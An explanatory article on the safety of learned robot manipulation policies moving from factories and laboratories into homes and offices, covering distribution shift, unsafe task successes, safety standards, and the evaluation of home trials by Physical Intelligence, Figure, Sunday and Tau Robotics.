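# Safety when robots trained in factories and laboratories move into homes and offices

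## What changes when a robot leaves the factory or the laboratory?

A mobile manipulator is a robot that moves around and handles objects with one or more arms. A typical one has a wheeled base, a jointed arm ending in a gripper, and cameras on the body and wrist. Until recently such robots worked mostly in factories, warehouses and research laboratories, but companies are now trying them in homes. Human-shaped robots are making the same move. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid robot safety and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

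Outside the factory or laboratory, a robot's control program must handle scenes unlike those it was trained on, and the people nearby may be children, guests or frail relatives instead of trained staff.

### How a robot learns a task

An older industrial robot repeats motions set by a programmer, which works because the part always arrives in the same place. Many newer robots run a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and other readings into movements. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) write a policy as $\pi(a \mid o, l)$. The policy takes one or more recent images $o$ and an instruction $l$, and returns a probability for each possible action $a$. In *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, each action for a simulated arm consisted of eight numbers: a target position for each of seven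 joints and a command to open or close the gripper. The simulator applied a new set fifteen times a second.

Engineers usually train a policy by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the images and the movements. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters so that the recorded movements become more probable, that is, so as to increase

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, l)$$

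over all the recorded moments $t$. The quantity of data varies enormously. Gao and colleagues recorded 10 demonstrations each for putting a carrot and a knife on a plate, and added them to a large existing dataset. For a second set of experiments, on two-armed robots, they had thousands of hours.

The recordings also leave out situations that matter for safety. Demonstrations typically show only successes, as Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. A policy trained on a thousand neatly placed glasses may have learned nothing about a glass that is tipping over. This is hard to fix because recording dangerous situations may put people and robots in danger, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*.

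A generalist policy is a single policy trained on many tasks, places and often robot types, and meant to work beyond its training examples. Many generalist policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers make a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text, much of it from the web, and training it further on robot demonstrations so that it accepts instructions in words and outputs movements.

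### A glass on a dark counter

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. Suppose developers have taught a robot to clear glasses from a bright, bare laboratory counter. It is then used in a home kitchen in the evening, where the counter is dark and a kettle and some bottles stand behind the glass. This version of the robot also has a shorter mast, so its camera sits lower. These differences are a distribution shift, even though every part of the robot works as designed.

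Darkness is probably the robot's smallest problem. In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), policies kept a success rate of 90 to 100% through new shadows, colour shifts and 500-fold changes in light intensity, though a transparent glass may well be a harder case than the average test object. Liao and colleagues, summarising earlier benchmarks, also rank lighting below camera viewpoint and object position as a cause of failure.

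The lower camera is worse because it can make the glass seem farther away than it is. Suppose the laboratory camera stood 60 cm above the counter and the kitchen camera stands 50 cm above it, with the same tilt. In the kitchen, the line of sight to the foot of a glass 60 cm away drops 50 cm over that distance. In the laboratory, a line with that slope reached the counter 72 cm away. If the policy's movements depended on this cue alone, the gripper would travel 12 cm too far and push the glass into the bottles. Real policies have other cues, such as the apparent size of the glass and the view from the wrist, so the error would usually be smaller.

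A change in camera position can still sharply reduce a robot's success rate. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark, one policy completed 68.2% of 1,000 cases with the original camera and 36.0% after a mild camera shift. When the same shift came partway through the task, the policy completed 51.7%, so starting with the original view helped. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports tests on a real robot with camera positions absent from training. A policy trained on several viewpoints managed a task with headphones and a stand in 5 of 30 attempts, and an improved training method raised that to 14. The improved method succeeded in all 30 attempts with a laptop lid, which is large and guides the hand by contact. The remaining failures came partly from thin objects and ambiguous depth, and a wine glass would present both problems.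 Gao and colleagues found that a much larger and more varied robot dataset improved several kinds of generalisation but did not significantly improve the response to new viewpoints.

However, *RoboArena* (2025), a comparison of generalist policies on varied real-world tasks, lists the ability to work across diverse viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds among the policies' main strengths. It bases this judgement on many episodes but does not measure how far performance drops from a baseline. Several of the policies also learned from DROID, a dataset in which the camera position varies. Sensitivity to the camera seems to depend heavily on what the training data covered.

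Clutter changes both what the robot sees and how it must move, for example by making the arm reach around a kettle. In *Distracted Robot* (2025), a real arm's success rate tended to fall as the number of surrounding objects rose from none to sixteen. Rearranging familiar objects can also make a robot fail. In the simulated tests of *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), success fell to zero on all five tasks when experimenters swapped the positions of two objects.

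So the gripper touches the glass in the wrong place and the glass leans. The next image shows the leaning glass, which looks even less like the demonstrations than the previous image did. The policy still returns a movement, because $\pi(a \mid o, l)$ assigns probabilities to actions for any image, and the arm keeps moving. Unless engineers add a way to detect the problem, a small position error can lead to a broken glass.

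### Three kinds of site

The robot's new surroundings also differ in who is there and who is in charge. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, defines an industrial environment as a "workplace where the public is excluded or restricted from access". ISO's published standard for industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, counts laboratories and warehouses as industrial and describes the people allowed in as working adults. By this test, a research laboratory is the same kind of place as a factory, but a home is not.

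| | Factory, warehouse or laboratory | Office | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Working adults | Employees, cleaners, visitors | All ages and abilities, guests, pets |
| Preparation | Employer trains the staff | Employer can train staff, hardly visitors | One resident may read the manual |
| Layout | Fixed, often planned around the robot | Walls and desks stay put; chairs, bags and cables move | Toys, laundry and furniture move daily; often stairs |
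| Risk assessment | Responsible employer, with safety specialists | Responsible employer, often without robot expertise | No safety engineer on site |

A workplace risk assessment in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) shows how much safety depends on the employer. It pairs each danger from a mobile robot with a remedy: a good layout plan for equipment lying on the floor, training for unqualified users, and a lower speed for a robot strong and fast enough to hurt a worker. The manufacturer of a home robot can set its speed, but no one can make a family with a toddler follow a layout plan.

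In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) worked with a panel of German experts in occupational safety and product certification to assess robots in a park, a library and a station underpass. They observe that industrial test methods are based on the assumption that the people near a robot are healthy working adults who have been introduced to the risks. Children and elderly people may not recognise a danger or get out of its way. For the park, the panel therefore built its own test objects: a standing and a squatting five-year-old made of simple cloth-covered shapes, a hiking pole, and a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick to represent the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera detected the objects in most trials, but missed the grill leg in at least one. Homes also contain thin objects, such as walking sticks and chair legs.

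An office shares features with both ends of the table. An office floor behind a locked door might meet ISO's definition of an industrial environment, but the reception area downstairs would not. The underpass resembled an office in having an operator in charge and strangers passing through. People there tended to keep their distance, partly because of a marked area around the robot's workspace. An office manager could mark off a corridor in the same way for an hour, but a family could not mark off its kitchen for long because it needs the room.

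### Failing a task, breaking things and hurting people

A robot can fail at its task, damage property or injure a person, and any of these can happen without the others. If the gripper misses the glass, the task has failed, but nothing is damaged and nobody is hurt. Some failures that lower a robot's success rate even result from caution. When Memmesheimer and colleagues scattered 23 pieces of litter for the park robot on a public lawn in Munich, it missed seven, mostly because it steered around people and so passed by the litter near them.

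A robot can complete its task and still create a hazard or cause damage. In an example from *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026), a robot in a kindergarten is told to place a can on a table and leaves it 2 cm from the edge. A child runs past and bumps the table, and the can falls. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a bag of chips but crushes the contents. By the usual measure the robot succeeded, although it damaged property without injuring anyone.

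Luo and colleagues call such cases "unsafe successes" and built 97 simulated tasks to count them. In one, the robot must move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. A policy that simply moves the can completes the task but lets the bottle fall. Across four policies, 33.7% of runs reached the goal but only 9.8% did so without breaking the safety condition, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. Each task contains a deliberately planted hazard, so that figure is a poor estimate for an ordinary kitchen, but it shows that measuring only success rates can miss unsafe behavior.

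*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary conditions by adding safety checks to existing simulated tasks. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop runs, but each broke at least one safety limit in 18 to 28% of its runs. A run broke a limit if, for example, the robot pushed a neighbouring object more than 5 mm, tilted a carried object more than 15 degrees or pressed with more than 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg load. Some of these violations would be harmless at home, such as moving a salt shaker by 6 mm. The simulated scenes contain no people, so the percentages are not injury rates.

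A robot can also appear safe merely because it does very little, so evaluators should report success rates alongside violation rates. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the policy with the fewest unsafe final states also completed the fewest tasks. They suspect that it rarely reached the final step.

### Hazard, risk and the safety function

Safety engineers use "hazard" and "risk" in a narrow sense. In the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a bowl of hot soup. The paper treats the robot's body, the object it carries and the object's contents as separate sources of danger. The arm can hit someone, the bowl can fall on a foot, and the soup can scald. The soup is a hazard even if the robot never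 spills it. The risk depends on how likely the soup is to spill on someone and how badly it would burn them, so it is higher with a toddler nearby than in an empty room.

The basic machine-safety standard ISO 12100, which ISO published in 2010, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" (quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding*, 2022). The standard does not cover domestic animals or property, so an injured cat or a shattered vase falls outside it, though the household would surely count both as harm.

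Engineers often reduce a risk by adding a safety function, a protective chain that runs from a sensor, through decision logic, to whatever stops or limits the machine. They rate each safety function by how likely it is to fail dangerously. The required rating depends on how severe the injury could be, how long people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it.

The park robot shows the traditional arrangement. It detected people with a depth camera and a bumper, but only the bumper was part of a safety function. Although the camera made collisions less frequent, the safety assessment could not rely on it. Memmesheimer and colleagues therefore drove the robot into force-measuring devices at 0.3 metres per second to test what would happen if the camera missed someone and only the bumper detected them.

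The main reason to keep the safety function separate from the program that does the task is that engineers need to know how often the safety function fails. They can analyse a bumper switch and its wiring part by part, and test the switch by pressing it ten thousand times. A policy's failure rate depends on the scene, as with the glass on the counter, and nobody can list in advance every kitchen where the robot will work. Separation also keeps the brake working when an image causes the policy to make a mistake. Developers also retrain policies often, and if the policy were the safety function, they would need new evidence of its safety after every update.

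Asking the policy to be careful helps little. When Luo and colleagues added a request to complete the task safely, the share of runs that were both successful and safe rose only from 9.8% to 10.1%. The share fell to 5.9% when they named the specific hazard in the instruction, largely because the policies completed fewer tasks.

The traditional arrangement has a limit that matters more in a home than in a factory. A bumper responds to contact, and other safety functions monitor quantities such as speed, force and distance. Sinha and colleagues give examples of household dangers that none of these would detect, such as a blanket left on a space heater or an uncut blueberry handed to a one-year-old, because the robot may move slowly and gently throughout. The danger depends on what the objects are and who receives them, and recognising it takes something like the learned program that the traditional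 arrangement was meant to keep out of the safety case.

Training can help with such dangers where developers have thought of them. In *HazardArena* (2026), a policy controlling a real robot arm learned only harmless tasks and then received matched hazardous instructions. It completed 39.6% of the hazardous tasks and 46.0% of the harmless ones. When the task was handing something to a baby, it completed 82% of the hazardous handovers and 89% of the harmless ones. After further training with examples of refusal, it completed no hazardous handovers in 100 trials and still completed 83% of the harmless ones. The experiment covered five families of task, and a real household will contain hazards outside them.

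## How well do learned robots work in homes they have never seen?

In September 2026 the robot company Figure tested a humanoid in 30 homes from which it had collected no training data. The robot completed 56% of the chores it attempted. Physical Intelligence has reported high scores from a handful of homes, but it gave credit for partly finished work. Both companies tested their own robots.

Earlier home trials were more modest. Dobb-E (2023) needed a few minutes of demonstrations in each new home, and OK-Robot (2024) combined ready-made vision and language models to fetch and drop off single objects.

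### π0.5 in three homes

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a VLA that controls a two-armed robot on wheels. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as fixed arms in other homes, laboratory robots and captioned images from the web.

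The policy works in two steps. From the camera images $o$ and a general instruction $l$, such as "clean the bedroom", it produces a smaller instruction $\hat{l}$, such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces the movements $a$ for that smaller instruction:

$$\pi(a, \hat{l} \mid o, l) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{l})\;\pi(\hat{l} \mid o, l)$$

In an unfamiliar home, the robot may choose a sensible action but fumble it, for instance because a drawer has an unfamiliar handle. It may also move competently but choose badly, as when Black and colleagues saw it open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

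Black and colleagues tested a robot in three kitchens and three bedrooms in real homes. The robot had learned the same chores elsewhere, so only the rooms and the objects were new. Its tasks were to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and many of them took two to five minutes. The researchers averaged the results of ten attempts at each task and concluded that the robot succeeded consistently in each home.

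Three homes are a small sample. If one home in three has something that makes the robot fail, such as stiff cabinet doors, three homes picked at random would all lack it about 30% of the time, since $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$.

To learn how much variety the training needed, Black and colleagues trained versions of the policy on housework recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of examples for each version, so only the variety differed. They tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms, where they could repeat the same conditions. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. A control version trained on recordings from the test rooms scored about the same as the version trained on 104 locations.

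The control suggests how much a struggling home robot would gain from training in the customer's home. If training in the test rooms adds little, unfamiliarity is probably no longer the main cause of the remaining failures, since the robot also fails in rooms it was trained in. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each version was usually tested on 40 attempts, so a real gap of ten percentage points could easily be missed. The company also set up the mock rooms itself, so they may resemble its training homes more than a customer's home would, although scores in the three real homes were similar.

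Recordings of housework alone were not enough. When Black and colleagues left out the data from other robots and the web, the version trained on 104 locations scored significantly worse, as did a version trained in the test rooms.

### Points for unfinished work

The π0.5 scores are percentages of the maximum points for each task. In the dish task, four dishes start near the sink, and the robot earns one point for picking up each dish and another for putting it in the sink. In the drawer task, it earns one point each for picking up the object, opening the drawer, putting the object in and closing the drawer. A robot that always did the first three steps but never closed the drawer would score 75% with a success rate of zero, and someone could walk into the open drawer.

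The scoring never deducts points, so a robot that picks up a plate and drops it on the floor earns one point out of two, the same as if it had set the plate back on the counter. A run in which it dropped and broke all four dishes would score 50%.

Black and colleagues also excluded cancelled attempts from some of the results, including attempts they cancelled because the robot failed. A customer would still experience those failures, so the scores may be somewhat high.

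A robot's partial score is sometimes only slightly higher than its success rate. Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, folded shirts on a type of robot for which the developers had no folding data. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, report that the model made 85.6% of the possible progress and had a success rate of 80%. Experienced human operators, steering the same robot through the task for the first time, made 90.9% of the possible progress and had a success rate of 80.6%.

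### π0.7 and unfamiliar instructions

Physical Intelligence presented π0.7 in April 2026. Ai and colleagues tested it in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms, on 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. The chores included tidying, using furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a high share of the instructions and clearly outperformed π0.5 and the intermediate model π0.6.

That share is for single instructions. If errors are independent, a robot that follows 90% of its instructions will complete a sequence of five without an error only 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$), and a sequence of six 53% of the time.

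Robots are usually trained only on successful runs, but Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy ones. They labelled each run with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any stretch in which the robot made a mistake. In use, they ask the policy for quality 5 and no mistakes. The labels let the policy learn from bad examples without copying them. However, a "mistake" here means something like a missed grasp or the wrong subtask, so the policy learns little about harm from the labels. The developers also ask for a speed that only about the fastest 15% of the recorded runs reached, which saves time but makes any collision more forceful.

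Unlike its predecessors, π0.7 could also do some chores for which it had no robot recordings. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. Ai and colleagues then used such coaching sessions to train a higher-level program to give the instructions, and the robot did roughly as well as it had with the human coach.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure used more homes and a stricter measure. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". The humanoid robot, Figure 03, ran policies called Helix 2.5. Its chores were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels.

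The 腾讯科技 news report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes the rules Figure used to test its robots on housework in 30 rented homes. In the living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It also had to fold the towels completely and place them in a basket. To make the bed, it had to pull the pillows and the corners of the cover into the top third of the bed and leave them flat. Partly finished chores earned no credit, and a run failed if a person stepped in for safety. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the recordings used to teach the chores.

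Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts at three chores, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), which describes the evaluation as blind. Figure calls the test "zero-shot", meaning it collected no data in the test homes, but the robot had already learned all three chores elsewhere, with a separate policy for each.

An all-or-nothing rule lowers scores more on longer chores. If a robot handled each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would clear the whole room in 56% of attempts ($0.96^{14} \approx 0.56$). Physical Intelligence's points system would give that robot about 96%.

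Figure attributes the result to Index, its large collection of recordings of people doing everyday work. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors have uploaded more than 16 million videos to its app. For comparison, the company trained a second version with the same design and the same recordings of the three chores, but without Index. That version succeeded in 9% of attempts in the 30 homes.

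The gap is far too large to be chance, and it shows that broad training before the chores helps enormously. It doesn't show whether videos of people are better for this than images and text from the web or recordings from other robots. According to 腾讯科技, the second version started from random settings, with no earlier training. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on images and text, as most VLAs do. A version of Helix 2.5 built that way might have done much better than 9%.

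爱范儿 also reports that Helix 2.5's success rate across the 30 unseen homes matched the rate Helix 02 had reached at a single site where Figure had collected data. This supports the same conclusion as the π0.5 control, but it is weaker evidence because the two Helix models differ in more than whether Figure had collected data at the test site.

Figure AI's robot coped with new rooms and new objects in more than half of its attempts, but the test gives no evidence that it can take on new chores. According to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), others in the industry say the model does not generalise at all. That seems too harsh if "generalise" means coping with new rooms and objects.

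Figure's own video shows a robot recovering from some errors. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes how the robot failed to grasp the last object in a living room, changed its angle and tried again. The robot took over five minutes to fold four towels.

### Why 420 attempts count for fewer

Attempts in the same home share the same sofa, gap beside the bed and lighting, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If Figure spread its attempts evenly, each home had 14. The robot might have succeeded about eight times in every home, or every time in 17 homes and never in the other 13. Both patterns give an overall success rate of about 57%, but in the second, the robot would always work for some buyers and never for others.

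Statisticians describe the resemblance between attempts in one home with a number $\rho$. It is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if the home decides everything. With $N$ attempts in total and $m$ in each home, the attempts carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 420 attempts in 30 homes, this gives:

| $\rho$ | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% margin around 56% |
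|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | ±5 points |
| 0.1 | 183 | ±7 points |
| 0.3 | 86 | ±10 points |
| 1 | 30 | ±18 points |

Results for each home would show which row is closest. The advantage over the 9% version survives even in the bottom row.

More attempts in the same homes would add little. At $\rho = 0.3$, doubling the attempts to 840 would raise the equivalent number from 86 to 92, while spreading the original 420 attempts over 60 homes would raise it to 150.

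The formula also assumes that the homes are a random sample of those where people will use the robot. Figure's homes were all rentals in one metropolitan area. Even a random sample of 30 homes has about a 21% chance of missing an obstacle found in one home in twenty.

### Which differences cause failure

An average over homes does not show which feature of a home made the robot fail. To separate the causes, Gao and colleagues built ★-Gen, a taxonomy that sorts changes by the part of the robot's policy $\pi(a \mid o, l)$ they affect. A new tablecloth is a visual change because the image $o$ differs, but the old movement still works. Asking for "the tumbler" when the training data had only "the glass" is a language change because the instruction $l$ differs. A higher counter is a behavioural change because the robot needs a different movement $a$. Many household differences combine these types.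 For example, a glass moved behind the kettle looks different and needs a different reach.

In experiments, openly available vision-language-action models (VLAs) often struggled when the wording of instructions changed. This is surprising, since they were built from models trained on vast amounts of text. Evidently, that training does not guarantee that a robot will reach for a glass when asked for a tumbler.

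Ai and colleagues found the same weakness in their older models. On an office desk, π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all handled plain requests such as picking up the spoon. When asked for an object one would use to eat soup, π0.7 did much better than the other two. It did better still when a second program gave it a generated picture of the desired result.

Better obedience also carries a risk. The training recordings showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse. The older models struggled to do this, whereas π0.7 put dishes in the bin as instructed. A household that changes its routines needs a robot that can adapt in this way, but it can no longer rely on the robot's trained habits to block a harmful request.

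Unfamiliar objects are a further difficulty. Black and colleagues placed five objects on a kitchen counter and asked π0.5 for one of them. They always put that object farther away than the rest, so that a robot ignoring the request would be right only about a fifth of the time. Training in more locations improved results faster for familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar ones. Leaving out the web data made little difference to ordinary chores but significantly hurt the handling of unfamiliar objects. The unfamiliar objects were a funnel, safety goggles, a pill bottle and two kinds of lighter. In a home with children, confusing the pill bottle or a lighter with something harmless could be dangerous, but the score treats every mix-up alike.

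In simulated household scenes, a robot's performance also depends on the position of its joints when a task begins and on whether anything blocks a camera. The simulations also confirm the sensitivity to wording, and their scores correlate closely with real-world results (0.96). Starting position is easy to overlook because a laboratory resets the arm before each attempt, while at home the robot may start one chore in whatever position the last one left it. An operator can at least control the starting position and where the robot stands.

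More varied training helps with many of these differences, but the improvement can be slow. In RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, zero-shot success rose from 29.6% to 44.7% as the number of training kitchens went from 5 to 2,500, or about 1.7 percentage points per doubling. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but if that pace held, no realistic number of extra kitchens would produce a reliable robot.

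The variety of tasks in the training data also seems to matter. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that covered the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks that neither version had seen, the one trained without the most diverse tasks did substantially worse. Ten thousand recordings of one chore in slightly different kitchens may therefore be less useful than a smaller set that covers many chores.

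### Familiar commercial sites

Robots do better at sites and tasks their developers know. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account from Ultra, a company that uses its models to pack online orders in customers' warehouses. Ultra's robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Remote staff step in when the robot gets stuck. If autonomy means the share of time without human help, staff would have controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

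The other company, Weave, folds clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. When the developers added Weave's recordings to the early training of π0.6, interventions per load fell by 50%, and the number of times the robot missed several grasps in a row fell by 42%. Data from the test rooms made little difference in the π0.5 control, but that control added only familiar tasks in new rooms. Weave's recordings probably helped more because they also included a different robot and a much wider range of clothes.

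Google DeepMind reported a similar success rate, 96%, for a humanoid robot that used its models to pick and pack parts in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

It is tempting to set 96% in a factory against 56% in a home and call the difference the cost of unfamiliar surroundings. But the tasks differ in length and difficulty, and the percentages count different things. Imagine that a robot puts 13 of 14 toys in a basket, and a remote worker then takes over for 30 seconds of a ten-minute job to deal with the last one. Three common measures would give very different results:

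| Measure | Example of its use | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chore completed without help | Helix 2.5 | 0% |
| Points for completed steps | π0.5 | 93% |
| Share of time without human help | Weave | 95% |

A fair estimate of how much unfamiliar surroundings reduce a robot's performance would require testing the same robot on the same chore, with the same measure, in both familiar and unfamiliar places. The π0.5 control comes closest to this and showed little difference.

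Rivière and Denain (2026) compared robots across many tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, and found that robots handle objects commercially where the task is simple and the surroundings are stable. One company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Amazon's Vulcan picks a wide range of goods from warehouse shelves in an area that people do not enter. Keeping people out of the robot's work area removes most of the risk to them, but this is not possible in a home.

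Rivière and Denain found that developers had mostly not shown that their robots could do household tasks in new places. The exceptions were laundry and tidying, which Rivière and Denain rated as validated in the laboratory. They rated kitchen cleaning, plant watering and taking out the rubbish lower, and cooking lowest.

Parts of their February 2026 review are now out of date. They saw no sign that Figure's tidying would transfer to new locations, but seven months later Figure tested it in 30 homes. They also listed unfamiliar appliances as an open problem, and π0.7 has since made progress on it. They suggest that a home robot would find a large market if it did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. Results are still well below that level, with Helix 2.5 completing 56% of its chores.

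### What the trials did not measure about harm

None of these trials measured harm. The developers did not count broken objects, record how hard their robots pressed or hit things, or track how close the robots came to people.

Figure's rule about safety interventions comes closest to measuring safety. But a run that a person stopped to prevent a collision and a run that left one toy on the carpet both count as one failure, so we can't tell how many of the 183 failures were dangerous. Some of the 237 successes may have been dangerous too. Luo and colleagues showed in simulation that a robot can reach its goal and still leave a hazard behind. For example, a robot that put all the toys in the basket would pass a check for that even if it left the basket at the top of the stairs.

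The way π0.5 moves its arms makes the missing force measurements more important. The policy issues target positions 50 times a second, and a simple controller drives each joint towards its target, without separate collision detection or path planning. For a joint at angle $q$ with target $q^{*}$, a controller of this type applies a turning force of roughly

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

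where $K_p$ sets how strongly the motor pulls towards the target and $K_d$ damps the motion. If a cupboard door or a child's arm blocks the joint, $q^{*} - q$ stays large and the motor keeps pushing until the policy changes the target. The strength of the motor, and any limit built into the hardware, would cap the force.

A robot's learned policy may be slow to detect contact. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of difficult robot tasks, who learned on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its robots have no force sensing. They can detect contact only indirectly, for example when the camera image changes or a joint stops short of its target.

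Planning ahead delays a robot's reactions. π0.7 computes 50 steps of movement at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a newer plan. At 50 steps a second, that takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A person's hand reaching across a counter at one metre per second travels 30 or 50 cm in that time.

Even if no one was injured in these trials, they would be too small to rule out rare injuries. With no injuries in Figure's 420 attempts, the statistical "rule of three" would put the 95% upper limit on the injury rate at about $3/420$, or one injury in 140 chores. A robot doing ten chores a day would complete 140 in two weeks. The true limit would be higher, because the rule assumes that attempts are independent, and attempts in the same home are not.

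## What goes wrong when robots work in occupied homes and offices?

People who live with a robot start it when it suits them, walk past while it works and leave things in its way. Public accounts of robots in occupied homes mention stalled robots, dripping taps, knocked-over belongings and residents who could not tell what the robot would do next, but contain very little about injuries. In one of the largest recent trials, the US company Sunday put its laundry-folding robot, Memo, into 20 households in autumn 2026.

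### Sunday's laundry robot

*狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) relays Sunday's results for its robot, Memo. Over several weeks, Memo completed 121 folding missions and handled 1,860 garments, or about 15 per mission. The homes were new to the robot, and Sunday did not retrain it for them. Remote staff controlled it for 0.2% of the task time, and their interventions lasted less than three minutes on average. Sunday recorded no hardware failures.

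A share of time reveals little about how often the robot needed help. Take $n$ missions of average length $T$, a share $a$ of the time without remote control, and interventions of average length $d$. The number of interventions is then

$$k = \frac{(1-a)\,n\,T}{d}$$

The published figures don't include the length of a mission. If the average was one hour, or about four minutes per garment, remote staff had control for $0.002 \times 121 \times 60 \approx 14.5$ minutes in total. That makes at least five interventions at just under three minutes each, or about 44 if the average intervention lasted 20 seconds. Staff would then have stepped in during more than a third of the missions, assuming no more than one intervention per mission.

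The measure also gives every minute of remote control the same weight. An operator who spent 20 seconds moving the arm away from a cat would lower the score by the same small amount as one who spent 20 seconds untangling a sleeve. Help from residents, such as picking up a dropped sock, would not lower the score at all, because the measure covers only remote control.

The 99.8% figure also doesn't measure how well Memo folded. 周 reports that the robot's model had a 99.1% folding success rate in an earlier evaluation by Sunday. If that rate held in the 20 homes and the errors were independent, Memo would have folded about 17 garments badly, and about one mission in eight would have included at least one bad fold ($0.991^{15} \approx 0.87$).

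Several companies have started with laundry, in part because a badly folded shirt hurts nobody. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) cites roboticist Ayanna Howard's point that a dropped garment usually isn't damaged. Folding also lets the robot stay in one area while people bring clothes to it, so it encounters fewer pets, children and pieces of furniture. Memo's record is therefore weak evidence of how safely a robot would carry plates or hot drinks around the same home.

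The results that 周 relays leave out most of what a safety engineer would want to know:

- how many interventions there were, and what prompted them
- how many missions the robot finished
- how often it dropped or damaged something
- how often it touched a person, a pet or the furniture
- how often someone pressed a stop button
- whether anyone was hurt
- who was at home during the missions, and how old they were

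The households were also volunteers from a waiting list, who may be more patient with a robot than most people and more willing to clear space for it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Sunday planned to select 50 households for late 2026. The company is still recruiting, so the results may change as more households join the first 20.

Sunday calls the trial the largest deployment so far of robots doing manipulation tasks in homes. At least one cleaning company has made more visits, although people steered its robots.

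### Cleaning robots and their remote operators

Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that the company announced the service in July 2026 as a pilot open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* explains that one trained employee controls each robot in real time for the whole visit and watches its camera feed, while software helps with balance and motor control.

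Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a journalist from the magazine booked a cleaning without at first mentioning the magazine. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. A co-founder of Tau said the robot stalled because heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The company waived the charge and offered a second visit, which went more smoothly, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

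A person was probably making most of the decisions when these mistakes happened. Any adult knows that a tap should be fully closed, and a human operator can easily recognise a bottle on an unfamiliar counter, so the cause may have been a narrow camera view, clumsy claw hands or a poor sense of how hard the robot was pressing. If so, an autonomous robot with the same body would still have some of these problems even if its policy matched a person's understanding of the kitchen. Two visits are too few to establish the cause, and the operator may just have been careless.

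Tau told the magazine that its robots can already vacuum and mop without human help, and that it had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. It trains its models on recordings of the cleanings.

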